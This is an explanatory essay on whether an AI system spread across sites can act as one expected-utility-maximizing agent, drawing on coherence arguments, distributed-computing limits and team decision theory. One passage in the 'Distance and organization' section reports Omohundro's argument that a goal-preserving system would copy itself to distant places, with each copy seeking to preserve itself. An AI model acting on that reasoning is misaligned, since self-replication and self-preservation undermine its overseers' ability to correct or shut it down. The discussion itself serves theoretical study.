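# Can an AI system spread over many places act as a single agent?

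## What it means for a spread-out system to act as one agent

A single AI system can run in many places at once. It can be one neural network spread across thousands of chips, many copies of the same model, or a team of AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages. People usually talk about such a system as if it were one agent with one set of goals. Some AI safety researchers go further and expect capable systems to become expected-utility maximizers, meaning that they choose whatever gives the highest average value under one utility function and one set of probabilities. The mathematics behind that expectation describes a single decision maker, but a system spread over several places may have several decision makers, and they may disagree.

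### Expected utility and its axioms

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Multiplying each payoff by its chance and adding the results gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3, which is the bet's expected monetary value. Expected utility applies the same arithmetic to decisions in general. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from this bet and makes two replacements. Utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, take the place of money. Credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, take the place of objective chances, which an agent seldom knows. The expected utility of an act a is then

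EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. The scale is arbitrary. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, changes no choice.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must look like for expected utility to describe its choices. Their theory concerns prospects, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and in its usual modern form it has four axioms:

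- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
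- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third prospect into both.

An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it maximized expected utility under some utility function, but the theorem does not require that function to be written down anywhere inside the system. Savage, Anscombe and Aumann later extended the theory to situations such as horse races, where nobody gives the agent the probabilities.

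### The coherence argument

None of this shows that an AI system will satisfy the axioms. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) gave a reason why it might. He conceded that a system with a complicated history need not obey anyone's list of axioms, but argued that a system that breaks them has what he called a vulnerability, a weakness that wastes its resources with no benefit from its own point of view. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will spend time and fuel driving round the loop and end up where they started. A coherence argument is an argument of this type, which claims that a system that is not an expected-utility maximizer will waste resources or lose them to others.

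Philosophers call it a money pump when another party collects what the agent loses. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting from A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap to C, another $20 to swap to B and another $20 to get back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

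A professor who foresaw where the swaps lead could stop early, and Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the simple pump. He then rearranges the offers. The professor starts with A and knows in advance that there will be up to three steps. The first is a chance to pay a little to settle on A, the second is a chance to settle on B, and the third is a choice between C and A. Settling at any step ends the sequence. At the third step the professor would choose C, which they prefer to A. They prefer B to C, so they would settle on B at the second step. They also prefer A to B, so they pay to settle on A at the first step, although they could have kept A for free by declining every offer. Gustafsson insists that the agent must know the schedule, since losing to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. That condition is hard to apply when an agent's knowledge is split between two places.

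A system can waste resources even without an opponent to exploit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) describes a hospital administrator with $100 million who cares only about how many lives the money saves. If the administrator spends it as well as possible, the choices will fit a single price per life. If that price is $500,000, for example, they will include every option that saves a life for less and none that costs more. The rule is slightly less exact when some options are too large for the budget to cover. If no single price fits, moving the same money between options would save more lives. Omohundro made a similar point about bodies. If a little more space would help the heart more than the lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space until both would gain equally from more. He called this the Resource Balance Principle and also applied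 it to subgroups within a group.

Yudkowsky also has a money pump for people who violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If a coin toss decides whether they get to play at all, they will pay a penny before the toss to switch from the certain $1 million to the 90% chance of $5 million. If they win the toss, they will pay a second penny to switch back.

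The remaining step is to argue that capable systems will get rid of such failures because the failures harm them. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in his car's bumper every day for a month. Natural selection removes only the flaws that circumstances bring out, and birds did not evolve around shiny bumpers. He argued that a self-improving AI would look for vulnerabilities in itself that nobody had exploited yet. Yudkowsky is more guarded. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so he expects only that people will be unable to spot the lapses of a machine far more capable than they are. He also notes that his demonstrations are not proofs. Researchers dispute whether theorems can replace them, partly because an agent may have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

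Bales doubts that the argument supports its conclusion. Nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance, but this is not a guaranteed loss. Making an agent's preferences immune to money pumps also takes effort that could have gone into making it better at finance, and an opponent can still lie to an immune agent. Bales accepts only the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation pushes systems some way towards expected-utility maximization. That seems the right reading of the original argument, and it leaves open how strong this pressure is when a system has many parts.

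### Two offices with two prices

Suppose one AI system trades computing time through two offices. Frankfurt sells an hour for $2.00 and Singapore buys an hour for $2.30. The hours are interchangeable, and the system cares only about its money and its usable hours. Each office is consistent on its own. Frankfurt acts as if an hour were worth at most $2.00 and Singapore as if it were worth at least $2.30, and neither office alone ever loses money through a series of trades that leaves its hours unchanged. But an outsider can buy an hour in Frankfurt, sell it in Singapore and keep $0.30. The system then has as many hours as it started with and $0.30 less. At 1,000 hours a day, it loses $300 a day.

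The professor's circle is back, but it now passes through two deciders, and an audit of either office alone would find nothing wrong. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentioned this possibility in passing, remarking that irrationality in a whole often comes from a conflict between parts that are each locally rational. The cure is internal arbitrage. When two parts of a system value the same thing differently, the system closes the gap by moving that thing to where its value is higher. Here Singapore would take its hours directly from Frankfurt. If moving an hour cost more than $0.30, there would be no free gain, and many price gaps in real markets persist for that reason.

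Gustafsson's condition about knowledge is hard to apply here, because Frankfurt knows only one price and Singapore knows only the other. The system as a whole has both prices, but no single part of it does. If the offices can tell each other their prices before the outsider trades, the loss is fully a failure of the system. If they cannot, the outsider knows more than either office, and it is less clear that anyone has been irrational.

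### Three standards of coherence

"Coherence", the consistency of a system's choices with one another, therefore needs a more exact definition when the system has several parts. At least three standards are relevant.

The two offices form an exploitable system, which means someone can trade with it in a way that leaves it worse off with nothing in return.

A system is jointly optimal if no other joint plan for its parts would do better on average, given what each part can know. This is the natural standard for an engineer. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) surveyed the design of large systems that have little or no central control. Each system has a "world utility", a function that rates the possible histories of the whole system, and they asked how to get the parts to serve it.

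A system is centrally representable if it behaves like one decision maker who has all the parts' information. This is closest to what people mean when they call a system a single agent.

The offices can stop losing money to traders without becoming jointly optimal. If they refuse to deal with outsiders and also fail to deal with each other, no trader can take money from them. But Frankfurt still uses some hours for work worth at most $2.00 an hour, while Singapore leaves undone work worth at least $2.30 an hour. Moving hours from Frankfurt to Singapore would therefore gain at least $0.30 for each hour moved.

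The best plan can also leave a system exploitable. If keeping the two price lists in step costs $500 a day and the outsider takes $300, the system does better to tolerate the outsider. Bales gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Firms under heavy competition still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle much or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

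When messages are slow, the parts of a system can follow the best joint plan available to them and still not act as a single, fully informed decision maker would. Suppose offices in Frankfurt and Singapore share one spare machine. Each morning, each office has an even chance, independent of the other's, of receiving an urgent job worth $10 that only this machine can run. Each must decide whether to claim the machine before it can hear from the other, and if both claim it, the jobs collide and the system loses $2. If both offices claim the machine whenever they have a job, exactly one job arrives on half the mornings and earns $10, and two jobs collide on a quarter of them, for an average of $4.50 a morning. If only Frankfurt ever claims it, the average is $5.00, and no other pair of rules does better. Someone who could see both offices at once would run a job on three mornings out of four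 and average $7.50. Under the best plan available to the offices, the machine stands idle on a quarter of all mornings while a $10 job waits in Singapore. A single decision maker with the same goal and all the information would run that job, although neither office has made a mistake.

The converse does hold if the imagined decision maker has the same goal as the parts. A centrally representable system is then also jointly optimal, because a plan that uses only part of the information cannot beat the best plan that uses all of it.

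### Which outcomes count

Each of these standards presupposes some view of what the system stands to lose. That view matters because, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in 2018, any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function may rate whole histories and not only end results. One such function gives an action the value 1 if the system would in fact take it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. Any record of behaviour is therefore consistent with coherence, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues.

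Apparent money pumps can be explained away similarly. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an airline boasts of having pumped a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and back, but the traveller isn't worried, having wanted the trip. The same could be true of the two offices. The system has lost nothing under a utility function that rates highest the history in which an outsider carries every hour from Frankfurt to Singapore and keeps thirty cents.

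Shah's objection is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the mathematics alone. But the claim that a system maximizes expected utility still has content if somebody fixes the outcomes that count before looking at the behaviour. For the two offices, these are money and usable hours at the end of the day, and by that measure the $300 is a loss. The outcomes can also be histories, as in Wolpert and Tumer's world utility, which the system can fall short of because the designer supplies it beforehand. As Bales observes, narrowing down the utility function takes real knowledge of the system, which the coherence argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

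### Distance and organization

A system can be spread out in two ways. In spatial spread, parts of the system observe and act at different places, called sites, so signals between them take time. In organizational spread, the parts have separate information, memories or goals. One neural network running on chips in two buildings has spatial spread but very little organizational spread. Two AI agents in the same rack, each with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation, can exchange signals in microseconds but may still work against each other.

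The remedy depends on why the prices differ. A faster link will help if Frankfurt charges $2.00 because news of Singapore's price hasn't arrived yet. But if Frankfurt charges $2.00 because its instructions reward the number of hours sold, while Singapore's reward the number of jobs finished, the gap will remain even when both offices know both prices.

Capable systems may have their own reasons to spread. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system that wants its goals to survive damage has a motive to place copies of itself far apart, so that losing one matters less. Each copy would still try to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goals than of the other copies' commitment. So a system that spreads out spatially for safety could end up spread out organizationally too.

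The opportunities for conflict also grow with the number of parts. A price gap can open between any two offices, so two offices have one pair that can conflict, ten have 45, and a hundred have 4,950. A shared price list would need only one link per office, but every office would have to read it before the prices changed again. Whether a spread-out system can act as one agent therefore depends on how much more coordination it needs to stay coherent as it spreads, and on how much it can supply.

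## How signal delay limits agreement between distant machines

No signal travels faster than light, so information from one site always reaches another after a delay. The delay matters more when more happens in the meantime. A committee that meets monthly can ignore a delay of five milliseconds, but a computer chip performs millions of operations in that time.

### The delay ratio

The neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expressed this as a single number for any computing system:

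S = length / (signal speed × step time)

The time a signal takes to cross the system is the system's length divided by the signal's speed. The delay ratio, S, is the number of processing steps that fit into that time. If S is well below 1, messages arrive before the next step begins, but if S is 1,000, information from distant parts of the system is a thousand steps old when it arrives.

Sandberg calculated an S of about 1 for the human brain, using a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of one millisecond. A microprocessor of 1999 had an S between 0.001 and 0.01. He put the Internet at about 3, only slightly higher than the brain, but did not give the step he used. His length of 1,000 km and signals near the speed of light imply a step of about a millisecond. He also mentioned intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would put S in the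 hundreds for the same step, so the Internet resembles a brain only loosely. In a later essay on planet-sized computers, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he gave the brain a range of 0.1 to 10 and a chip about 0.3.

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre, so a message between two data centres 1,000 km apart takes 5 milliseconds. Frankfurt and Singapore are about 10,000 km apart, so a message between them takes at least 50 milliseconds. S depends heavily on which step is chosen, so the table gives it for one cycle of a chip, one token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step) and one action in a longer task.

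| Step that the sites must share | Time per step | S at 1,000 km | S at 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cycle | 0.5 nanoseconds | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Token | 20 milliseconds | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Action in a long task | 1 minute | 0.00008 | 0.0008 |

All three rows can describe the same machines. Chips 1,000 km apart that needed each other's results every cycle would wait ten million cycles after each cycle of work. Two copies of a language model at the same distance could exchange a message after every token, since a question and its answer would take 10 milliseconds, half the time of one step. Chips that run one neural network together may exchange results many times per token, so they fall between these two cases. To tell whether a system is too spread out to act as one, we need to know which of its steps the sites have to share.

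The formula also gives the largest size a system can have if each step takes a given time. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and light covers 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds. Sandberg concluded that a mind running as software at human speed could extend about 30,000 km, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delay began to slow it down. In fibre the limit would be 20,000 km, which is still enough to join any two places on the Earth's surface by the shortest route. Faster minds have to be smaller, and a system that takes a step every nanosecond and must keep all its parts synchronised is limited to centimetres. A system the size of a planet can manage only about 25 steps a second. Real networks are slower than these figures imply, because cables take detours and switching equipment adds delay.

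### Fast layers under slow ones

People react quickly even though their brains as a whole are slow. According to Sandberg, this is because low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower systems above them step in when needed. He conjectured that a mind with more such levels could grow much larger without losing its unity at the top level. Each small region would stay synchronized internally, and the regions would exchange messages less often. S can then stay near or below 1 at every level, even if a signal takes millions of the fastest steps to cross the whole system.

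The two offices could each set their own prices from one millisecond to the next and agree once a second on a range that both must stay within. With a message delay of 50 milliseconds, S for the shared step is only 0.05. If the range is two cents wide, an outsider who buys in one office and sells in the other can make at most two cents on an hour of computing time. The offices still contradict each other, but only within a limit they have chosen. Layering helps less if the fast decisions depend closely on one another, as when both offices want the same machine at the same moment.

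Sandberg's evidence that a mind stays unified at its top level is weaker than his account of speed. He notes that the conscious mind takes credit for actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier, and that people still experience themselves as one after losing the main connection between the halves of the brain. Both examples concern how a mind experiences itself. A system could feel unified and still be exploitable, because none of the three standards of coherence depends on whether the system believes it is unified.

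Sandberg's later essay also includes a calculation that counts against very large unified minds. A slower computer produces less heat, so it can be larger. In his example, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth and lets the radius grow from 470 metres to 470 km. The radius of the region that can stay in step grows only about 32-fold, because it depends on the step time alone. The larger computer therefore contains roughly 30,000 times as many separate regions. Sandberg concluded that such a system becomes less unified as it grows.

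### What machines can know about each other

Two sites can fail to agree even when S is tiny, because the sender of a message may not know whether it arrived. The standard illustration is the two-generals problem, which Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, trace to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured on the way.

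General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A cannot rely on B until B's confirmation arrives, and B cannot rely on A without knowing that the confirmation arrived. More confirmations do not help. Suppose a plan worked after some number of delivered messages. The general who sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other would have to attack even if that message were lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the plan works with one fewer. Repeating the argument removes all the messages and leaves two generals who attack without having communicated, which the problem rules out.

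Halpern and Moses explained the failure by distinguishing several ways a group can know something. In their usage, a machine knows a fact if it holds in every situation that fits the machine's own record of events. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone with all the members' records would know it. The Frankfurt and Singapore offices had distributed knowledge of the gap between their prices, although neither office knew about it. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

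The extra levels of knowledge can change what people are able to do. Suppose two children have muddy foreheads, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both answer no. Each child then reasons that the other would have answered yes on seeing a clean forehead, so when the father asks again, both answer yes. Without the announcement they could never work it out, because neither knew that the other knew at least one child was muddy.

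A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and each message that gets through adds at most one level. From this Halpern and Moses derived three results, each under different assumptions:

- If messages can get lost, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. The generals therefore never attack.
- The same holds if every message arrives but there is no upper limit on how long it takes.
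- If every message arrives within a fixed time, but there is even a slight uncertainty about exactly when messages arrive and machines start, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge.

Uncertainty about how long a message takes to arrive can prevent two machines from reaching common knowledge of its contents. Suppose a message arrives either immediately or after exactly one second, and carries no record of when it was sent. The sender has to wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so the sender has to wait another second to be sure that the receiver knows that the sender knows. Each further round takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds. If the message always took exactly one second, or even exactly one hour, its contents would be common knowledge once that time had passed. Common knowledge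 would also be possible after one second if the machines shared a perfect clock and the message included the time it was sent.

Computers still reach agreements all the time, as Halpern and Moses pointed out, because most tasks do not need certain and exactly simultaneous action. The two-generals problem rules out certainty, but machines can often guarantee to act within a short interval of each other, or can accept a small risk of failure. Suppose General A decides to attack at dawn whatever happens and sends ten messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. General B attacks if any of them arrives. A then attacks alone only if the enemy captures all ten, a one in ten billion chance. An expected-utility maximizer would accept that risk unless it considered a lone attack billions of times as bad as a victory is good.

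### Agreement when a machine may stop

A database kept in several places has to record each transaction everywhere or nowhere. If a machine stops responding halfway through, the others must decide without it or wait. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that under certain conditions no method can guarantee a decision.

In their version, each machine starts with a 0 or a 1. All machines that decide must choose the same value, and each value must be possible in some circumstances, which rules out always choosing 0. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but with no limit on the delay. The machines follow fixed rules without randomness and have no synchronized clocks. At most one machine may stop, and the others cannot tell a stopped machine from a slow one. The theorem is that any method that never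 produces two different decisions can run forever without any machine deciding.

The argument concerns open positions, in which either value could still win depending on when each message arrives. At least one starting position must be open. If none were, changing the machines' starting values one at a time would eventually reach a point where a single machine's value switched the outcome from 0 to 1. But if that machine stopped before doing anything, the others would have to reach the same decision whichever value it started with. Fischer and colleagues then showed that from any open position the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the outcome open. An unlucky series of delays can therefore postpone the decision for ever, even though every message arrives and no machine stops.

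The theorem does not establish how likely such bad luck is. The decisions that machines do reach can still always agree, but the machines may wait forever to decide. One remedy is to treat a machine as stopped if it stays silent past a time limit, but this requires some knowledge of how long messages take. Another is randomized agreement, which Fischer and colleagues mentioned in their conclusion, citing a method that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983. A machine that sees no clear majority tosses a coin to choose its next vote. The endless delay in the proof depends on what each machine will do next, which coin tosses make unpredictable. In a simplified case with three undecided machines, all three coins match in a quarter of the rounds. The chance that they have still not matched after 20 rounds is about 0.3%, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. The machines therefore reach a decision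 with probability 1, but without a guaranteed deadline.

### Copies that pass for one memory

If the sites of a centrally representable system keep separate copies of what they know, those copies have to behave like a single memory. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot always manage this and also keep answering every request when the network fails. Two years later Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it. Engineers know the result as the CAP theorem, after three properties:

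- Consistency: the operations look as if one machine had carried them out one at a time, each at a single instant.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance: the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

In the proof, every link between Frankfurt and Singapore is cut, and someone then changes a price in Frankfurt. Because the system is available, the change goes through. When someone later requests the price from Singapore, the machine there must also respond. It has not received the change, so it returns the old price, whereas a single machine would have returned the new one.

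Availability in this sense sets no deadline, so the theorem holds even if a service may take a year to reply. It also holds if every machine has a timer and every message that survives arrives within a known time. But timers help when the network is working. A machine can wait for the longest possible round trip and, if no reply has come, answer with the best value it has. Such a service gives wrong answers only if messages get lost. Without timers, no service that always answers can guarantee this, because a machine can't tell a lost message from a slow one. When the link is down, the offices have to choose between refusing some requests and answering from old data. A bank might refuse, while a web cache serves the old page.

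Keeping copies of a memory consistent takes time even when nothing fails. *PRAM*, by Jonathan Sandberg (not the author of the delay ratio) and Lipton (1988), described a shared memory that is faster than others because it can reach an inconsistent state, along with programming techniques to avoid the effects. In 1994, Attiya and Welch's *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* gave an exact form of a limit that Lipton and Sandberg had found. It requires only sequential consistency, which means that all operations must appear to have happened in some single order that preserves the order of each machine's own operations. In any sequentially consistent memory with at least two cells, the longest time for a write plus the longest time for a read is at least one message delay, even if all clocks agree perfectly and every message takes exactly the same known time.

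Suppose offices in Frankfurt and Singapore share a spare machine, and each office has a cell in shared memory that contains 0 until it claims the machine. To claim it, an office writes 1 in its own cell and then reads the other's. If both offices do this at the same moment and finish in less than 50 milliseconds, no message can have arrived, so both read 0 and both take the machine. No single order of the four operations could produce this result. Each office reads after it writes, so the last operation must be a read, and it would return 1 because both cells would already contain 1.

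Attiya and Welch also gave two methods that reach the limit when clocks are perfect, which shows that the limit is exact in that case. In the first, every site keeps a copy and reads from it instantly. A site that writes sends the new value to all the others and waits one message delay, and then all the copies change at the same moment. In the second, writes are instant and each read waits. If the offices read their shared notes 1,000 times for every change, they would wait 50 milliseconds per change with slow writes and 50 seconds with slow reads. Perfect clocks also allow linearizability, a stricter condition, with no extra delay. It requires the single order to match real time wherever one operation ended before another began. With imperfect clocks, linearizability requires more waiting than sequential consistency, because neither reads nor writes can be instant in every case, while sequential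 consistency still allows one of the two to be.

Removing an item from a shared store is harder than reading it. Attiya and Welch proved that adding an item to a shared queue can be instant, but removing one takes at least a full message delay in the worst case. If removal were faster, two sites could each take the same last item before either received a message from the other.

### Computations that need no coordination

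All these limits apply to tasks in which one site's action can spoil another's, and many tasks are not like that. The CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity") separates the two kinds. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured it in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved a version. According to Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if more input never takes away any output:

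if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

Here S and T are sets of input facts (this S is not the delay ratio), and P(S) is the set of conclusions that the program draws from S. "Consistent" means that the final output does not depend on the order in which messages arrive. In Ameloot's definition, a program coordinates if it has to send messages however the data is distributed, even when one machine already holds all of it. It sends those messages to establish that no more facts are coming. A program that runs without coordination may still need messages to move facts to where it uses them.

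Hellerstein and Alvaro compared two routine jobs in large computer systems, deadlock detection and garbage collection. In a deadlock, program A waits for program B while B waits for A, perhaps through a longer chain. Detecting one means finding a connection, which is monotonic. A machine that finds such a circle can report it immediately, because further information can reveal more circles but cannot remove this one. Garbage collection deletes data that nothing refers to any more, so it requires establishing that there is no connection, which is not monotonic. A machine that knows of no reference to a piece of data has to hear from all the other machines before it can safely delete it, because any of them may hold a reference.

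The same job can sometimes be monotonic in one form and not in another. In an Amazon design, several servers keep copies of a customer's shopping cart, and the customer's requests may reach them in different orders. Adding items is monotonic, because two servers can combine their lists. Removing items is not, but the servers can keep a second list of removed items that also only grows. Checkout remains a problem, since a server may process it before some of the changes have arrived. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a later design in which the customer's browser sends a list of all earlier changes along with the checkout. Each server waits until it has processed everything on the list, so it doesn't have to check with the other servers for missing changes. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite measurements in which some advanced data stores spent 90% of their time waiting for coordination, while a store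 designed to avoid it ran more than 100 times as fast.

The theorem depends on assumptions about timing. Ameloot's proof covers networks in which messages can take any length of time. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that one half of the theorem fails if machines work in synchronized rounds and broadcast their messages to all, because some non-monotonic programs can then also run without coordination, under a suitably adapted definition of coordination. This exception is limited, since something must still keep the rounds synchronized. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves both halves again in a different model of distributed computing.

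*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) is a further extension that covers tasks with more than one acceptable output. In one example, three people vote for candidate a or b. Once two votes for a have arrived, a machine can announce the winner without waiting for the third. If the first two votes differ, it can safely announce that there is no majority so far. But closing the polls at that point would be a commitment, which requires coordination. Hellerstein uses the term for an irrevocable decision that rules out possibilities the remaining ones can't make up for.

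Parts of an AI system can share a goal and still choose conflicting plans. Suppose two sites have the same information and two plans are equally good, but only if both sites follow the same one. Choosing one plan rules out the other, and the sites may choose differently. Sharing information can't prevent this, because both sites already have all of it. Hellerstein says participants can avoid such conflicts by coordinating before anyone chooses or by letting only one of them choose. A tie-breaking rule fixed in advance also works, because it leaves only one acceptable output.

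### A search and a shared budget

Suppose offices in Frankfurt and Singapore each search half of an archive for reports of a drug's side effect. Frankfurt finds reports 3 and 8, and Singapore finds 12 and another copy of 8. Each office can publish its findings immediately, and the combined list will contain 3, 8 and 12 whichever message arrives first. If the link breaks, Frankfurt can still correctly say that there are at least two reports, but not that there are only two, because Singapore may have found others. The offices need to coordinate only when someone wants to know that the list is complete.

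Suppose the offices share a budget of $100 and each finds something worth buying for $70. Each sees $100 in its own copy of the account and pays, so together they spend $140. If both could confirm a purchase in less than 50 milliseconds, neither would have heard about the other's. From everything it had heard, each office could conclude that at least $70 was left, but news of one more purchase would have overturned that conclusion. Spending from a shared budget is therefore not monotonic, and it resembles taking the last item from a queue.

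The offices could keep the only valid account in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt office can then spend without delay, but the Singapore office must wait 100 milliseconds to send a request and get a reply, and it cannot spend at all when the link is down. If their clocks are synchronized, the offices could share the delay instead. Each office marks its request with the time, sends it to the other and waits 50 milliseconds. By then it has received any earlier request from the other office. The earlier request wins, and ties go to Frankfurt. This is safe only if no message takes longer than 50 milliseconds.

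They could also divide the money in advance and give each office $50. Then neither office ever waits or overspends, even if the link between them breaks. But neither can make a $70 purchase, even though there is $100 in the account. Giving Frankfurt $70 and Singapore $30 helps only if the opportunity turns up in Frankfurt. A single decision maker who saw both offices would put the money wherever the opportunity was.

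The loss is much smaller when the budget is large compared with each purchase. If the two offices split $100,000 equally, each can make 714 purchases of $70 before it runs out. It can ask the other for more money well before then, so no purchase has to wait for a reply. When money runs short, or when both offices want something that cannot be divided, they must either wait for each other or make the best choice they can without agreement, based on what each expects the other to see and do.

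## Pursuing one goal from different information

When messages arrive too late to affect a decision, each part of a system has to act on what it has seen itself. It can still take the other parts into account if a designer decides beforehand what every part will do in each situation it might meet. Economists developed the mathematics of such plans in the 1950s. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) began with a deliberately simple form of organization, and *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) examined how to choose rules for its members.

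### The team decision problem

A team, in this theory, is a group of deciders who share one goal but see different things. Let θ be the state of the world, with known probabilities, and let y_i be what part i observes of it. A rule γ_i gives an action for every observation that part i could make. The team decision problem is to choose all the rules together so as to maximize

E[u(γ_1(y_1), …, γ_n(y_n), θ)]

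where u is the shared utility function and E is the average over the possible states. The parts need no contact when they act, because the rules are already in place.

Under the best plan, only Frankfurt ever claims the spare machine it shares with Singapore. Suppose Singapore has a $10 job one morning. If it claims the machine, it is equally likely to earn $10 or cause a collision that costs $2, for an average of $4. If it holds back, Frankfurt's job runs half the time, for an average of $5. Singapore therefore maximizes expected utility by leaving its own job undone.

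The same is true of every part in every best plan. The team's average is a sum over the observations that part i might make:

E[u] = Σ P(y_i) × E[u | y_i]

Changing what part i does after one observation changes only that observation's term. If another action made that term larger, switching to it would raise the total, so the plan would not have been the best. Each part therefore maximizes expected utility given its own information and the other parts' rules.

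A plan that neither office can improve by changing its own rule may still not be the best plan for the two together. Suppose Singapore's jobs are worth only $9, and the offices have settled on a plan in which only Singapore claims the machine. This plan averages $4.50 a morning. If Frankfurt has a $10 job, claiming the machine would average $4 and holding back averages $4.50, so Frankfurt holds back. Singapore knows that Frankfurt never claims, so it is right to claim. Yet the plan in which only Frankfurt claims would average $5.00. Control theorists call the $4.50 plan person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, a distinction that *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) sets out formally. The same problem arises in the Hi-Lo game, which Karpus and Gold discuss in *Team Reasoning* (2016). Two players win a large prize if both pick Hi,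 a small one if both pick Lo, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to pick Lo, each does best by picking Lo too.

Radner found conditions that rule out the trap. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates his theorem, whose main condition is that the cost must be a smooth, convex function of the parts' actions taken together. Such a function has no low point above its lowest, so if some technical requirements are also met, rules that no small adjustment can improve are the best overall. If the costs are also quadratic and all the uncertainty is normally distributed, the best rules are linear functions of what each part observes, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026). The theorem does not cover claiming a machine, because that is a yes-or-no choice.

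### Acting without a shared belief

A purchase of computing time meets the conditions. Suppose tomorrow's need differs from the usual level by θ hours, and each of two offices measures θ with an independent error. Both errors and θ are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Each office buys some hours, and the cost is the square of the gap between the total bought and θ.

Frankfurt's best estimate of θ is half its own reading, because the error varies as much as the need does. It expects Singapore's reading to equal that estimate. If Singapore buys a fraction c of its own reading, Frankfurt should buy (1 − c)/2 of its reading to cover the rest of the expected need. Both use the same fraction when c is one third. If Frankfurt reads 6 and Singapore reads 9, they buy 2 and 3 hours, a total of 5.

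Someone who saw both readings would estimate θ at (6 + 9)/3, which is also 5. The team has done exactly what a fully informed decider would do. Yet Frankfurt estimated the need at 3 and Singapore at 4.5, so nobody in the team believed it was 5. The pooled estimate is higher than either because two high readings are stronger evidence of a high need than one. The rules allow for this without either office learning that the other's reading was high.

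A single agent that acts repeatedly can replace its whole history of observations with one running estimate of the state of the world. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that teams generally have no such estimate. Each member has to consider the state of the world as well as what the others may have seen and will do.

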